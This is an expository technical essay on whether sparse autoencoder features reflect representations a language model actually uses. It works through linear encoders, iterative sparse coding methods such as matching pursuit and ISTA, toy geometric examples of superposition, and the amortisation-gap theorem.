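# Whether sparse autoencoder features are the representations a network actually uses: the argument from the linear encoder

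## What a sparse autoencoder computes, and what it means for a network to use a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They became a central tool for language models after two 2023 papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues), reported parts with recognisable meanings, such as apostrophes, legal terms or strings in base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). Researchers still disagree about whether the network itself works with these parts or whether they are only a convenient description of its activity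 from outside. Much of the disagreement concerns the SAE's encoder, which computes how strongly each part is present by applying a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called its activation. We can think of this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Bricken and colleagues analyzed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model, so each activation there is an arrow in 512 dimensions.

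Interpreting the neurons one at a time does not get far. A single neuron in that model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most interpretability work therefore looks for directions that cut across neurons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, illustrate the idea with an image network: the activation for a picture of an elephant, plus the activation for a picture of a pink ball, comes close to the activation for a picture of both. A feature, on this view, is a property of the input that the network records by adding a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly the property is present. That vector is the feature direction. (The word is slippery. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, dictionary elements and circuit components among the things that interpretability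 researchers call features.)

Features with perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other, but a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 such directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. Features whose directions overlap can then interfere with each other. Networks can still work despite this because features are sparse. Only a few are active on any one token, so interference is uncommon.

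A two-dimensional example shows the effect of interference, and we will use it again for the algorithms below. Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0.8,0.6)$ and $d_3=(0,1)$. Each direction has length 1, so the inner product of two of them measures their overlap: 0.8 for the first and second, 0.6 for the second and third, and 0 for the first and third. If only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the activation is $(0.8,0.6)$. Its inner products with the three directions are 0.8, 1 and 0.6, so features 1 and 3 also appear to be active, even though they are absent.

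### The autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues write an activation $x$ as a sum over features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. The directions together form the dictionary. The list of strengths for one activation is its code. To compute the code, the SAE's encoder applies

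$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)$$

The encoder subtracts the offset $b_d$ (the trained version of $b$), takes the inner product of the result with each row of the matrix $W_e$, adds a bias for each feature, and replaces negative values with zero using a rectified linear unit (ReLU). A negative bias sets a threshold that the inner product must exceed for the feature to be active. Row $i$ of $W_e$ is the reading direction of feature $i$. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat x = W_d f + b_d$, where the columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions.

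Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The squared error is smaller when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. The second term adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of feature strength, which drives most strengths to zero. The columns of $W_d$ must keep length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, with no change to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They note that the loss does not depend on what the network later does with the activation, and they treat the downstream effects as an independent check on the features.

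Later designs mostly change the nonlinearity. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, whereas a thresholded ReLU would also subtract the threshold from the values it keeps. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' values, but all these values come from a single linear map, so the encoder is still linear in the sense that matters here.

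### Two problems in one network

An SAE simultaneously learns a dictionary and computes a code for each activation given that dictionary. Lewis Smith argues in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* that these steps are logically separate, although the symmetrical appearance of the encoder and decoder tends to obscure this. Once training has produced a dictionary, one can discard the encoder and compute the codes another way.

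The older method of sparse coding keeps the two apart from the start. Olshausen and Field introduced it, as *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) recounts, to reproduce the response properties of neurons in the mammalian visual cortex. For each activation it solves an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{z}\ \tfrac12\|x-(Dz+b)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The dictionary matrix $D$ holds the feature directions, and $z$ is the code. We write $z$ instead of $f$ because an optimiser finds this code, whereas an encoder predicts $f$. The method alternates between improving the dictionary using the current codes and solving for the codes again. A stricter version replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of nonzero entries in $z$.

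Solving for $z$ means recovering thousands of strengths from a few hundred numbers. Compressed sensing, the theory of when a sparse vector can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries, explains why this can work. Klindt and colleagues state that if at most $K$ of $N$ features are active, recovery succeeds with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds some constant times $K\log(N/K)$. For 131,072 features with 50 active at once, $K\log(N/K)$ is about 390. The layer has 512 dimensions, so recovery is conceivable, though the number of dimensions required also depends on the constant, and the theory assumes the dictionary is known. Finding the very sparsest code is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time in every case, so practical methods approximate it by choosing features greedily or solving an easier problem.

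**Matching pursuit** is the greedy one. It keeps a residual, the part of the activation that the features chosen so far leave unexplained.

1. Set the residual to the activation, less the offset.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every feature direction, and choose the feature with the largest absolute value.
3. Give that feature a strength equal to the inner product.
4. Subtract the feature's contribution from the residual, and return to step 2 until the code has as many features as the cap allows.

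On the toy activation $(0.8,0.6)$, matching pursuit chooses feature 2 at strength 1, which reduces the residual to zero and removes the false evidence for features 1 and 3. A TopK rule with $k=2$ and the same inner products would also have kept feature 1, at 0.8, because it picks all its features at once. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) draws this contrast. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) replaces the SAE's encoder with matching pursuit.

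Greedy selection can also fail. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the activation is $(1,1)$. Its inner products with the three features are 1, 1.4 and 1, so matching pursuit starts with feature 2, which is absent. The basic algorithm never revises an earlier choice. A refinement, orthogonal matching pursuit, refits the strengths of all chosen features after each step, and gradient pursuit does approximately the same in a form that suits graphics processors. Neither would fix this case. With two features active in only two dimensions, no method could identify them from the activation alone, because 1.25 of feature 2 plus 0.25 of feature 3 also makes $(1,1)$ with just as few features.

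**ISTA**, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, solves the penalised problem and adjusts all strengths together. With non-negative strengths, one round is

$$z^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(z^{(t)} + \mu D^{\top}\big(x-b-Dz^{(t)}\big) - \mu\lambda\Big)$$

Each round rebuilds the activation from the current code and finds what is missing. It then takes a gradient step, changing each strength by $\mu$ times the inner product of its direction with the missing part. Finally, it applies the threshold, subtracting $\mu\lambda$ from every strength and setting negatives to zero. The penalised problem is convex, so for a small enough step size $\mu$ the rounds converge on a best solution, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. Matching pursuit has no such guarantee. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also notes that in the ISTA family, unlike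 in matching pursuit, a feature can drop out in one round and come back in a later one.

With $\mu=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, ISTA treats the toy activation $(0.8,0.6)$ as follows.

| Round | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

After one round, all three features are on. In later rounds, feature 2 gains only a hundredth per round, while the two features that aren't in the input slowly fade. Feature 2 settles at 0.9 instead of its true strength of 1 because the penalty applies to all feature strength, even that of features that are really present. SAEs trained with the same penalty also show this shrinkage.

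### The encoder as a single step

The first round of ISTA is worth a closer look. Start from an empty code, $z=0$, and set $\mu=1$. The formula collapses to

$$z^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(D^{\top}(x-b)-\lambda\big)$$

This is the SAE encoder, with $D^\top$ for $W_e$ and $-\lambda$ for the bias. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) works this out in general and shows that the other common encoders arise the same way. If the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths, the first step gives JumpReLU with a threshold of $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. If the number of active features is capped at $k$, it gives TopK.

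The gradient in the second round contains a term missing from the first, $-D^\top D z$, through which each active feature suppresses the features it overlaps with, in proportion to the overlap. Statisticians call this effect explaining away. In the standard example, used in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), wet grass could mean rain or a sprinkler, but a wet roof points to rain and so makes the sprinkler less likely, even without direct evidence about the sprinkler. A single pass ends before this correction can happen, and Vafaii and colleagues prove for a simple model that no single projection can fully reproduce it when features overlap.

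The SAE can partly compensate, because its $W_e$ need not equal $D^\top$ and training can adjust its rows so that the one step lands closer to the right code. Bricken and colleagues describe the encoder as a linear, amortised approximation to stronger sparse coding algorithms. "Amortised" means that the work of solving for codes happens once, during training, and a fixed function that needs little compute then predicts the code of every new activation. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost compared with solving each case separately.

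### Why the reading direction can differ from the feature direction

In the toy plane, the feature direction of feature 1 is $(1,0)$. This direction is a poor detector because it returns 0.8 whenever feature 2 fires. The vector $(1,-\tfrac43)$ is better. Its inner product is 1 with $d_1$ and 0 with $d_2$, so it gives the correct strength of feature 1 however active feature 2 is. This vector tilts away from $d_2$, and its cosine with $d_1$ (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is only 0.6. However, feature 3 now lowers the reading and can hide feature 1. Tilting the detector doesn't work for feature 2, which has a neighbour on each side, and the case for iterative optimisation starts from features in that position.

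Cunningham and colleagues made the encoder and decoder share their weights, partly because they thought the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it should be the same or nearly so. They noticed some loss of performance on the activations of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers of neurons inside a transformer. Bricken and colleagues let the two directions differ and found that they did. Three of their features responded to different kinds of base64 string and had similar feature directions, but their reading directions were further apart, which helped distinguish the features.

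Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, measured the difference between a feature's two directions in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, a summary of which Anthropic published with the original paper. In his SAE, trained on another one-layer model, the median cosine between them was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. In his explanation, which matches the toy case, the encoder learns the best direction to project onto given the interference from similar features, whereas the decoder learns to approximate the feature's true direction regardless of interference. However, more than half of Nanda's features belonged to a cluster that almost never fired, and these had nearly the same reading direction but different feature directions. If the median includes them, it probably understates how well the two directions agree in ordinary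 features.

Other measurements vary widely. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of 0.57 and finds that the cosine falls as a feature's nearest neighbour gets closer, as the interference account predicts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a mean of about 0.8 for published SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-9B, with early layers down to about 0.55, and much lower values for a set of SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Interference may not explain the whole gap between the encoder and decoder directions. *Aligned Training* (2026) finds that the distribution of their inner product across features has two peaks, and conjectures that features with a value near or below zero are artefacts of training. It also observes that in practice researchers detect a concept with the encoder and steer the model with the decoder, and that it is not obvious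 which is the "true" direction.

### Three things "the network represents this feature" can mean

Suppose an SAE has a feature that fires on legal text, and someone concludes that the network represents legal text. That conclusion could mean any of three things, which are distinct in much the same way as the conditions that *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets for representation: a state must carry information about something, the system must be able to exploit that information, and exploiting it must contribute to the system's behaviour.

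The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that knowing the activation reduces one's uncertainty about whether the text is legal. Information can be present in this sense even if it is hard to extract, like the message in an encrypted letter. An activation close to the input carries information about almost any property of the current token, including whether its number of letters is prime, and nobody would infer from this that the network uses that property.

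A stronger claim is that a later layer can read the feature, which depends on that layer as well as on the activation. Linear representation is the hypothesis that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the further hypothesis that a linear map can recover each feature's strength from that sum. The toy plane satisfies the first by construction but fails the second, because no linear map can recover three independent strengths from two numbers. Even when a linear map succeeds, that doesn't establish how the network reads the features. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that even where information is linearly decodable, a network may also encode information non-linearly and use it in later processing.

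The strongest claim is that the network uses the feature causally, meaning that its later computation depends on the feature's value, and changing that value changes the output in the way the feature's meaning predicts. The standard test is ablation, which subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation and then runs the rest of the network. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes, the main effect was to lower the model's score for "s" as the next token, which fits the feature's meaning. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a model need not rely on a feature just because a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) can decode it.

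A line of algebra shows why. Take a neuron in the next layer with input weights $w$. If the SAE's sum is accurate, the neuron receives

$$w\cdot x \approx w\cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

Feature $i$ affects this neuron only through $w\cdot d_i$, the overlap of the neuron's weights with the feature direction. If that overlap is zero for everything that reads the activation, the feature has no effect, however well the SAE detects it. The SAE's own reading direction, which is part of the researcher's tool, does not appear in the expression. Whether the network's weights perform a similar reading is a separate empirical question.

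The dispute over linear encoders depends on inferences from one of these three claims to another. Anthropic's researchers preferred an SAE partly because they feared that iterative optimisation would find features that are present but that the network cannot read. Their critics answer that a linear encoder may miss features the network can read. After showing that the network could read a feature, either side still has to show that it does. Bricken and colleagues were careful on this point in 2023, taking an agnostic position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

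## The argument for a linear encoder

By 2023, sparse coding researchers had stronger methods than the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bricken and colleagues tried several before settling on the SAE, which they describe as a weak algorithm for dictionary learning (finding a set of feature directions from data). They chose it partly for scale and partly because they worried that the stronger methods would find features of no use to the network.

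### The reasons given in 2023

The amount of training data matters because most features are rare. Bricken and colleagues report that theirs typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. The rarest of these turn up about 8,000 times in the 8 billion activations they used, but only once in a million. They also found that training on more data made the features look "sharper" and easier to interpret. An SAE can handle this much data because it computes each code in one pass. A round of ISTA multiplies by the dictionary twice, so fifty rounds take about a hundred times as much computation as the encoder's single multiplication.

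Bricken and colleagues also mention "significant issues with overfitting" with the classic methods, which means fitting the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones. According to their statement of author contributions, early experiments with both traditional dictionary learning and SAEs clarified the challenges of the traditional methods. These experiments used toy problems and small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Toy problems and digit classifiers are very different from language models, so this is weak evidence about how the same methods would perform on a transformer.

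The other reason is that iterative methods might be "too strong", in that they could extract features the network itself can't access. Solving a compressed sensing problem exactly is NP-hard, so the network can't be doing that. An SAE, by contrast, has nearly the same architecture as the MLP layers in a language model, so it should be about as good as they are at recovering features from superposition. Bricken and colleagues call this a concern, and they don't claim to have seen an iterative method extract a feature the network can't access.

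### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Interpretability researchers want features that the network itself can read from its activations.
2. The network's means of reading are limited. In particular, it does not solve exact compressed sensing problems, which are NP-hard.
3. Iterative methods can recover some features that lie beyond those means.
4. An SAE's encoder has the same form as an MLP layer, so it is about as good as the network at recovering features from superposition.

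A modest conclusion one could draw from these premises is that the network could read the features an SAE finds, and that a feature only an iterative method finds is suspect. A strong one is that the SAE's features are the ones the network uses. Bricken and colleagues don't spell out either conclusion, but later readers have needed one of them to get from the choice of encoder to a claim about the network.

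Premise 2 is surely true, but it rules out very little. The classic methods don't solve the NP-hard problem either. As Bricken and colleagues say, they relax the problem or search greedily. Matching pursuit with a cap of 50 features is just 50 rounds of simple arithmetic, and NP-hardness doesn't prevent a network from doing that. Premise 3 therefore also requires that the network doesn't run an approximate iterative method. Lewis Smith supplies this step in the 2024 Google DeepMind update, where he restates the concern and calls it important. He writes that it seems implausible that the network recovers features from superposition with an iterative algorithm, a judgement that has to be tested on networks.

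Premise 4, that the SAE and the network are about equally good at reading features, combines the claims that the network can do at least as much as the SAE and that it can do no more.

The "at least" claim is nearly true by construction. A neuron in an MLP layer does to its input exactly what a ReLU encoder does to the activation for one feature, so a neuron with the feature's reading direction as its weights would read the feature just as the SAE does. (A TopK encoder also compares features with each other, which a neuron doesn't do.) But this argument only covers individual features. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary has 256 times as many features as their model's MLP layer has neurons, so a layer of that size could not give each feature its own neuron.

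The "no more than" claim needs further support, because a resemblance to one layer is weak evidence of what a stack of layers can do. The claim is safest in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a transformer with a single layer. They trained the SAE on the activations inside its MLP, after which the model applies only the MLP's output weights, a normalisation step and the map to token scores. They describe the effect of features on those scores as approximately linear. The model has no later layer that could correct for interference. A deep language model does, and whether its later layers correct for interference is an empirical question.

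The first half of the modest conclusion, that the network could read any given SAE feature, follows from the form of the encoder. The second half, that a feature found only by iteration is suspect, depends on what deep networks can do, and the premises don't justify a stronger claim about such features.

### Why the strong conclusion does not follow

None of the four premises is about what the network does with a feature. A neuron with the right weights could read it, but training may never have produced such a neuron. Bricken and colleagues point out that because the SAE learns only from activations, its features could in theory reflect structure in the text alone and be irrelevant to how the network functions. This is consistent with their agnosticism about whether models are composed of features at all, though they thought it telling that similar features appeared in two models trained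 from different random starting points.

In "Towards Monosemanticity", the evidence that the network uses some features came from interventions. One feature fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Another test fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, to check that the change in the output matched the interpretation. This is good evidence of causal use, but it doesn't depend on the encoder being linear. A researcher could run the same tests on a feature found by matching pursuit, and if it passed, the method used to find it would no longer be a reason to doubt that the network uses it.

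A linear encoder also doesn't guarantee that a feature reflects anything in the network. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features in many of their dictionaries that fire on about one token in ten million. Almost none were interpretable, and the cluster appeared to be an artefact of the SAE's training rather than a property of the transformer.

The problem also appears outside language models, in settings where the true features are known. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) introduces a benchmark that strictly obeys the linear representation hypothesis and comes with a full list of true features. It also proposes a technique that helps dictionary learning methods, including SAEs, recover those features better. If these methods need such a technique even on data built to suit them, we can't assume that an SAE's output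 on a real network is the list of features the network has.

### How the encoder limits the dictionary

An SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together, so the encoder affects which features the dictionary contains as well as detecting them. A direction that the encoder can't detect reliably will not remain in the dictionary after training.

The loss function shows why. Take a feature with direction $d$ of length 1, and let $r$ be the part of the activation that all the other features leave unexplained. If the encoder gives the feature strength $f$, the loss on this activation changes by

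$$\|r-f d\|^2-\|r\|^2+\lambda f \;=\; f^2-2f\,(d\cdot r)+\lambda f$$

Suppose the feature is present at strength $s$ and the other features account for everything else. Then $d\cdot r=s$, and an encoder that outputs the correct strength changes the loss by $-s^2+\lambda s$. If the feature is absent but interference makes the encoder output $s$ anyway, then $d\cdot r=0$ and the loss rises by $s^2+\lambda s$. With $s=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, each correct activation lowers the loss by 0.9 and each false one raises it by 1.1. The feature therefore lowers the loss overall only if there are fewer than about 82 false activations for every 100 correct ones.

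Training can reduce false alarms by tilting the reading direction or raising the threshold, but only so far when a feature has close neighbours on several sides, like feature 2 in the toy plane. If no setting reduces them enough, the loss is lower when the feature never activates, so training will deactivate it or turn its direction towards something easier to detect. An iterative method that removed the false alarms would keep the same direction, because using it would lower the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurs.

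The encoder's mistakes also affect the directions that survive. The gradient of the squared error with respect to a feature direction is $-2f(x-\hat x)$, which is zero whenever the feature is off, so the direction is updated only on tokens where the encoder activates the feature. If those tokens are a mixture of two concepts, the direction will tend towards a mixture of the two.

Some features stop firing altogether. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, another contributor to the Google DeepMind update, explains that the sparsity penalty pushes a feature's strength down whenever it fires, while a feature that fires too rarely gets too little gradient to become useful again. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found about 2% of features dead in the smallest, with 1 million features, and about 65% in the largest,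 with 34 million. They expect better training procedures to prevent some of these deaths, so not all of them are due to the linear encoder. Bricken and colleagues tried to revive dead features by pointing them at activations that the SAE reconstructed badly, but a revived feature still has to pass through the same encoder.

Experiments on synthetic data, where the true dictionary is known, support the same conclusion. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, mixed 16 features into 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. Sparse coding and an SAE with a multilayer encoder but the same kind of decoder each recovered the true directions roughly 10% better than an ordinary SAE. This is a tiny problem, but it isolates the encoder rather well. *Projecting Assumptions* gives a related result for concepts that no linear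 boundary separates. Its SAE, SpaDE, has an encoder that allows nonlinear boundaries, and it identifies concepts that other SAEs fail to detect.

A dictionary can be poor for reasons other than the encoder. In the synthetic experiments of *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, SAEs learned substantially wrong directions, and solving for better codes with those same directions did not fix the problem. Classical dictionary learning did better on small problems, but its directions were also poor with 5,000 features.

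This filtering partly helps the 2023 argument, because every direction in an SAE's dictionary had to be one that a linear encoder could detect. Smith used an iterative method to compute codes from such a dictionary, and considered this much less vulnerable to the concern because an SAE had learned the directions. He did not recommend the method as a standard replacement for the encoder, since nobody had yet studied in detail how interpretable its codes are. The filtering also means that we learn little from a feature's absence from the dictionary. The network may not have the feature, or the SAE may have been unable to detect it well enough to keep it.

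### The parallel with linear probes

Researchers had already made a similar argument about probes. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer of an image network to predict the image's class. An activation can't contain more information about the class than the image does, so a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle do well on the raw pixels. But the linear classifiers did better from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio thought linear classification was the right thing to measure because the network's last layer is itself a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to put the information into a form it can use.

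In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a test to address the worry about powerful probes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. The network could not have learned these labels, so a probe that predicted them well must have memorised them. Linear and nonlinear probes identified parts of speech about equally well, but the nonlinear probes were much better at learning the random labels. High accuracy from a nonlinear probe is therefore weaker evidence about the network, since the probe may have learned the task itself.

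The case for linear encoders relies on the same intuition, but a probe learns from labels, which give it knowledge that the network may not have. A sparse coding algorithm is trained only on activations, which its code has to reconstruct. It can't memorise that a certain word is a noun, but it can remove interference that the network never removes. The danger is extra computation more than extra knowledge, and this would probably do less damage than a memorised answer.

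Even with a linear encoder, dictionary learning can pick up regularities of the text. Bricken and colleagues ran something close to a control task by training an SAE on a transformer with randomised weights. The random network's features had a higher median score than the real network's on an automated measure of interpretability, apparently because more of them fired on one particular token and so were easy to describe. The real network's features did better in human ratings and in a test of their effects on the output. Both SAEs used the same kind of linear encoder, which did not prevent one of them from finding easily described features in an untrained network.

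### Later versions and rejections of the argument

Anthropic's follow-up puts more weight on results. Templeton and colleagues introduce the SAE as an approximation of dictionary learning that appears to be very effective, and refer readers to the 2023 paper for more of the motivation. They also report that their features become less specific when they fire weakly. They leave the cause open, but the possible causes they list include the SAE's architecture and interference inside the model. If interference also makes a feature less specific when Claude uses it, the SAE is describing the network correctly, but if Claude uses the feature without that interference, the loss of specificity is a defect of the SAE.

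O'Neill and colleagues reject the argument outright, calling linear encoders "overly restrictive" because a transformer's representations emerge from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. But that concerns how the network computes an activation, and Bricken and colleagues were worried about how later layers read it. Later layers can read the result of a long computation in a very simple way, as the last layer of Alain and Bengio's image networks does. The objection would be stronger if it were about reading, since an activation in the middle of a deep network also has many rounds of computation ahead of it.

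Other critics start from the accuracy of the codes. Klindt and colleagues blame the linear encoder for poor recovery, and suggest that such failures might explain why SAEs do not always extract the same features across training runs or models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls existing encoders "near-linear" and replaces them with one that runs for five rounds. It cites Gregor and LeCun's 2010 finding that single-step encoders are not expressive enough even when the dictionary is fixed. According to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), language models can store features in denser superposition than an SAE's linear decoding can reach.

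Bricken and colleagues could accept that last claim. They expected some features to be beyond the reach of a linear encoder, and took this as a reason not to try to recover them. The 2026 papers hold that the SAE should have found these features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* also notes that each round of its iterative encoders, on its own, is still subject to the limits of linear reading. In that respect, an iterative encoder is a stack of simple steps, much like the layers of a transformer, which makes it harder to assume that the network could perform one such step but never several.

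## The argument for iterative optimisation: features a linear encoder cannot read

An activation can determine a feature's strength exactly even though no linear encoder computes it. If a network stores features this way, an SAE will miss or misreport some of them. This argument against the linear encoder relies on the same mathematical fact as the 2023 worry about iterative methods.

Early work on superposition did not separate storing a feature from reading it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer can select such a feature in a single step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng quote this passage in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) as an example of treating linear representation and linear accessibility as one hypothesis. Their definition of accessibility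 requires the linear reading to come within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of each feature's strength on every input under consideration.

### Three features in a plane

The toy plane we used earlier can't separate the two hypotheses, because some activations there have more than one equally sparse code. We need an example in which the right code is unique. Take three directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

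$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Strengths are never negative, and at most two features are active at once.

Every activation now has exactly one code. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation where it was, and no other change to the strengths does. All the codes that fit a given activation therefore differ only by such a shift. Just one of them has no negative strengths and at least one zero, namely the one we get by subtracting the smallest strength from all three. In the picture, the three directions cut the plane into three wedges, and each wedge belongs to one pair of features. (The ban on negative strengths matters. Without it, features 1 and 2 at strength 1 would give the same activation as feature 3 at strength −1.)

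Suppose a linear encoder computes feature 1's strength as $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot y+b)$, where $y=(y_1,y_2)$ is the activation. When only feature 1 is active, the output must equal the feature's strength at every level, so $w\cdot d_1=1$ and $b=0$. When feature 2 is also active, the output must not change, so $w\cdot d_2=0$, and likewise $w\cdot d_3=0$. These three inner products sum to 1, but the directions sum to zero, so the inner products must also sum to zero, and therefore no choice of $w$ and $b$ works.

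A slightly more complicated formula does work:

$$f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(y_1+\frac{|y_2|}{\sqrt3}\right)$$

In the wedge between $d_1$ and $d_2$, solving for the strengths gives $f_1=y_1+y_2/\sqrt3$. Between $d_1$ and $d_3$, the $y_2$ term changes sign, so using $|y_2|$ covers both cases. In the remaining wedge, where feature 1 is absent, the expression inside the ReLU equals minus the smaller of the other two strengths, so the output is zero.

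The absolute value is the only new operation, and it requires one more layer, since $|y_2|=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-y_2)$. A small network with one hidden layer can therefore read a feature that no single layer can, without using an optimiser. We can't tell from this geometry whether trained language models contain anything like that hidden layer.

An iterative method reaches the same result in several steps. Let feature 1 be active at 0.4 and feature 2 at 1, which gives the activation $(-0.1,0.87)$. This points slightly away from $d_1$, so feature 1 looks absent. ISTA, with no penalty and a step size of $\tfrac23$, leaves feature 1 at zero in the first round and sets feature 2 to 0.53. In the second round it subtracts feature 2's estimated contribution from the activation, and feature 1 rises to 0.11. By the tenth round the estimated strengths are 0.39 and 0.99. An encoder that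 stops after the first round and uses the feature directions as its reading directions does not detect feature 1.

Here explaining away works in the opposite direction from how it worked in the earlier toy plane. The features overlap negatively, so the first pass misses a feature that is present instead of detecting ones that are absent.

The geometry also shows why training a better reading direction doesn't help. Feature 1 is active in two of the three wedges, which cover 240 degrees. A linear reading with a threshold can only divide the plane along a straight line, so it cannot separate this region from the rest. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* makes the general point that a boundary that is linear in the features' strengths need not remain linear after the network compresses the features into fewer dimensions.

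A linear encoder may still fit its training data perfectly. For example, $w=(1,1/\sqrt3)$ has inner products 1, 0 and −1 with the three directions, so with a ReLU it returns feature 1's strength correctly whenever the active pair is 1 and 2, or 2 and 3. It fails when features 1 and 3 are active together, because feature 3's strength is subtracted from feature 1's, but training data that never contains this pair won't reveal the error. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests SAEs with this kind of split, in which two pairs of features appear in training and the third appears only in the test.

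### The amortisation-gap theorem

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt generalised this example by proving that, under certain conditions, an SAE with a linear encoder always has an amortisation gap above zero. Their theorem concerns $m$ features stored in $d < m$ dimensions, with at most $k$ features active at once and $k \geq 2$. They assume that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, which means that it roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code. Different codes then give different activations, because two codes with at most $k$ active features differ by a vector with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and the dictionary sends no such vector to zero. They also assume that $d$ is at least $k\log(m/k)$, so that compressed sensing can recover the code from the activation.

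The proof generalises our two-dimensional argument. It uses a table of the encoder's outputs before the ReLU, with a row for each feature active alone and a column for the encoder's reading of each feature.

1. The diagonal entries have to equal the true strengths. The others have to be zero or negative, so that the ReLU removes them.
2. Now activate two features together. Because the reading is linear, the response is the sum of the two rows. It must still give both strengths correctly, so neither feature may lower the other's reading, and the entries that were allowed to be negative have to be zero.
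3. The table is therefore diagonal, with $m$ nonzero entries, and has rank $m$. But every response has passed through an activation with $d$ dimensions, which limits the rank to $d$. Since $d$ is smaller than $m$, this is a contradiction.

Step 2 is why $k$ must be at least 2. If only one feature were ever active, negative entries would do no harm. In the plane, for example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$ returns feature 1's strength perfectly as long as features never co-occur.

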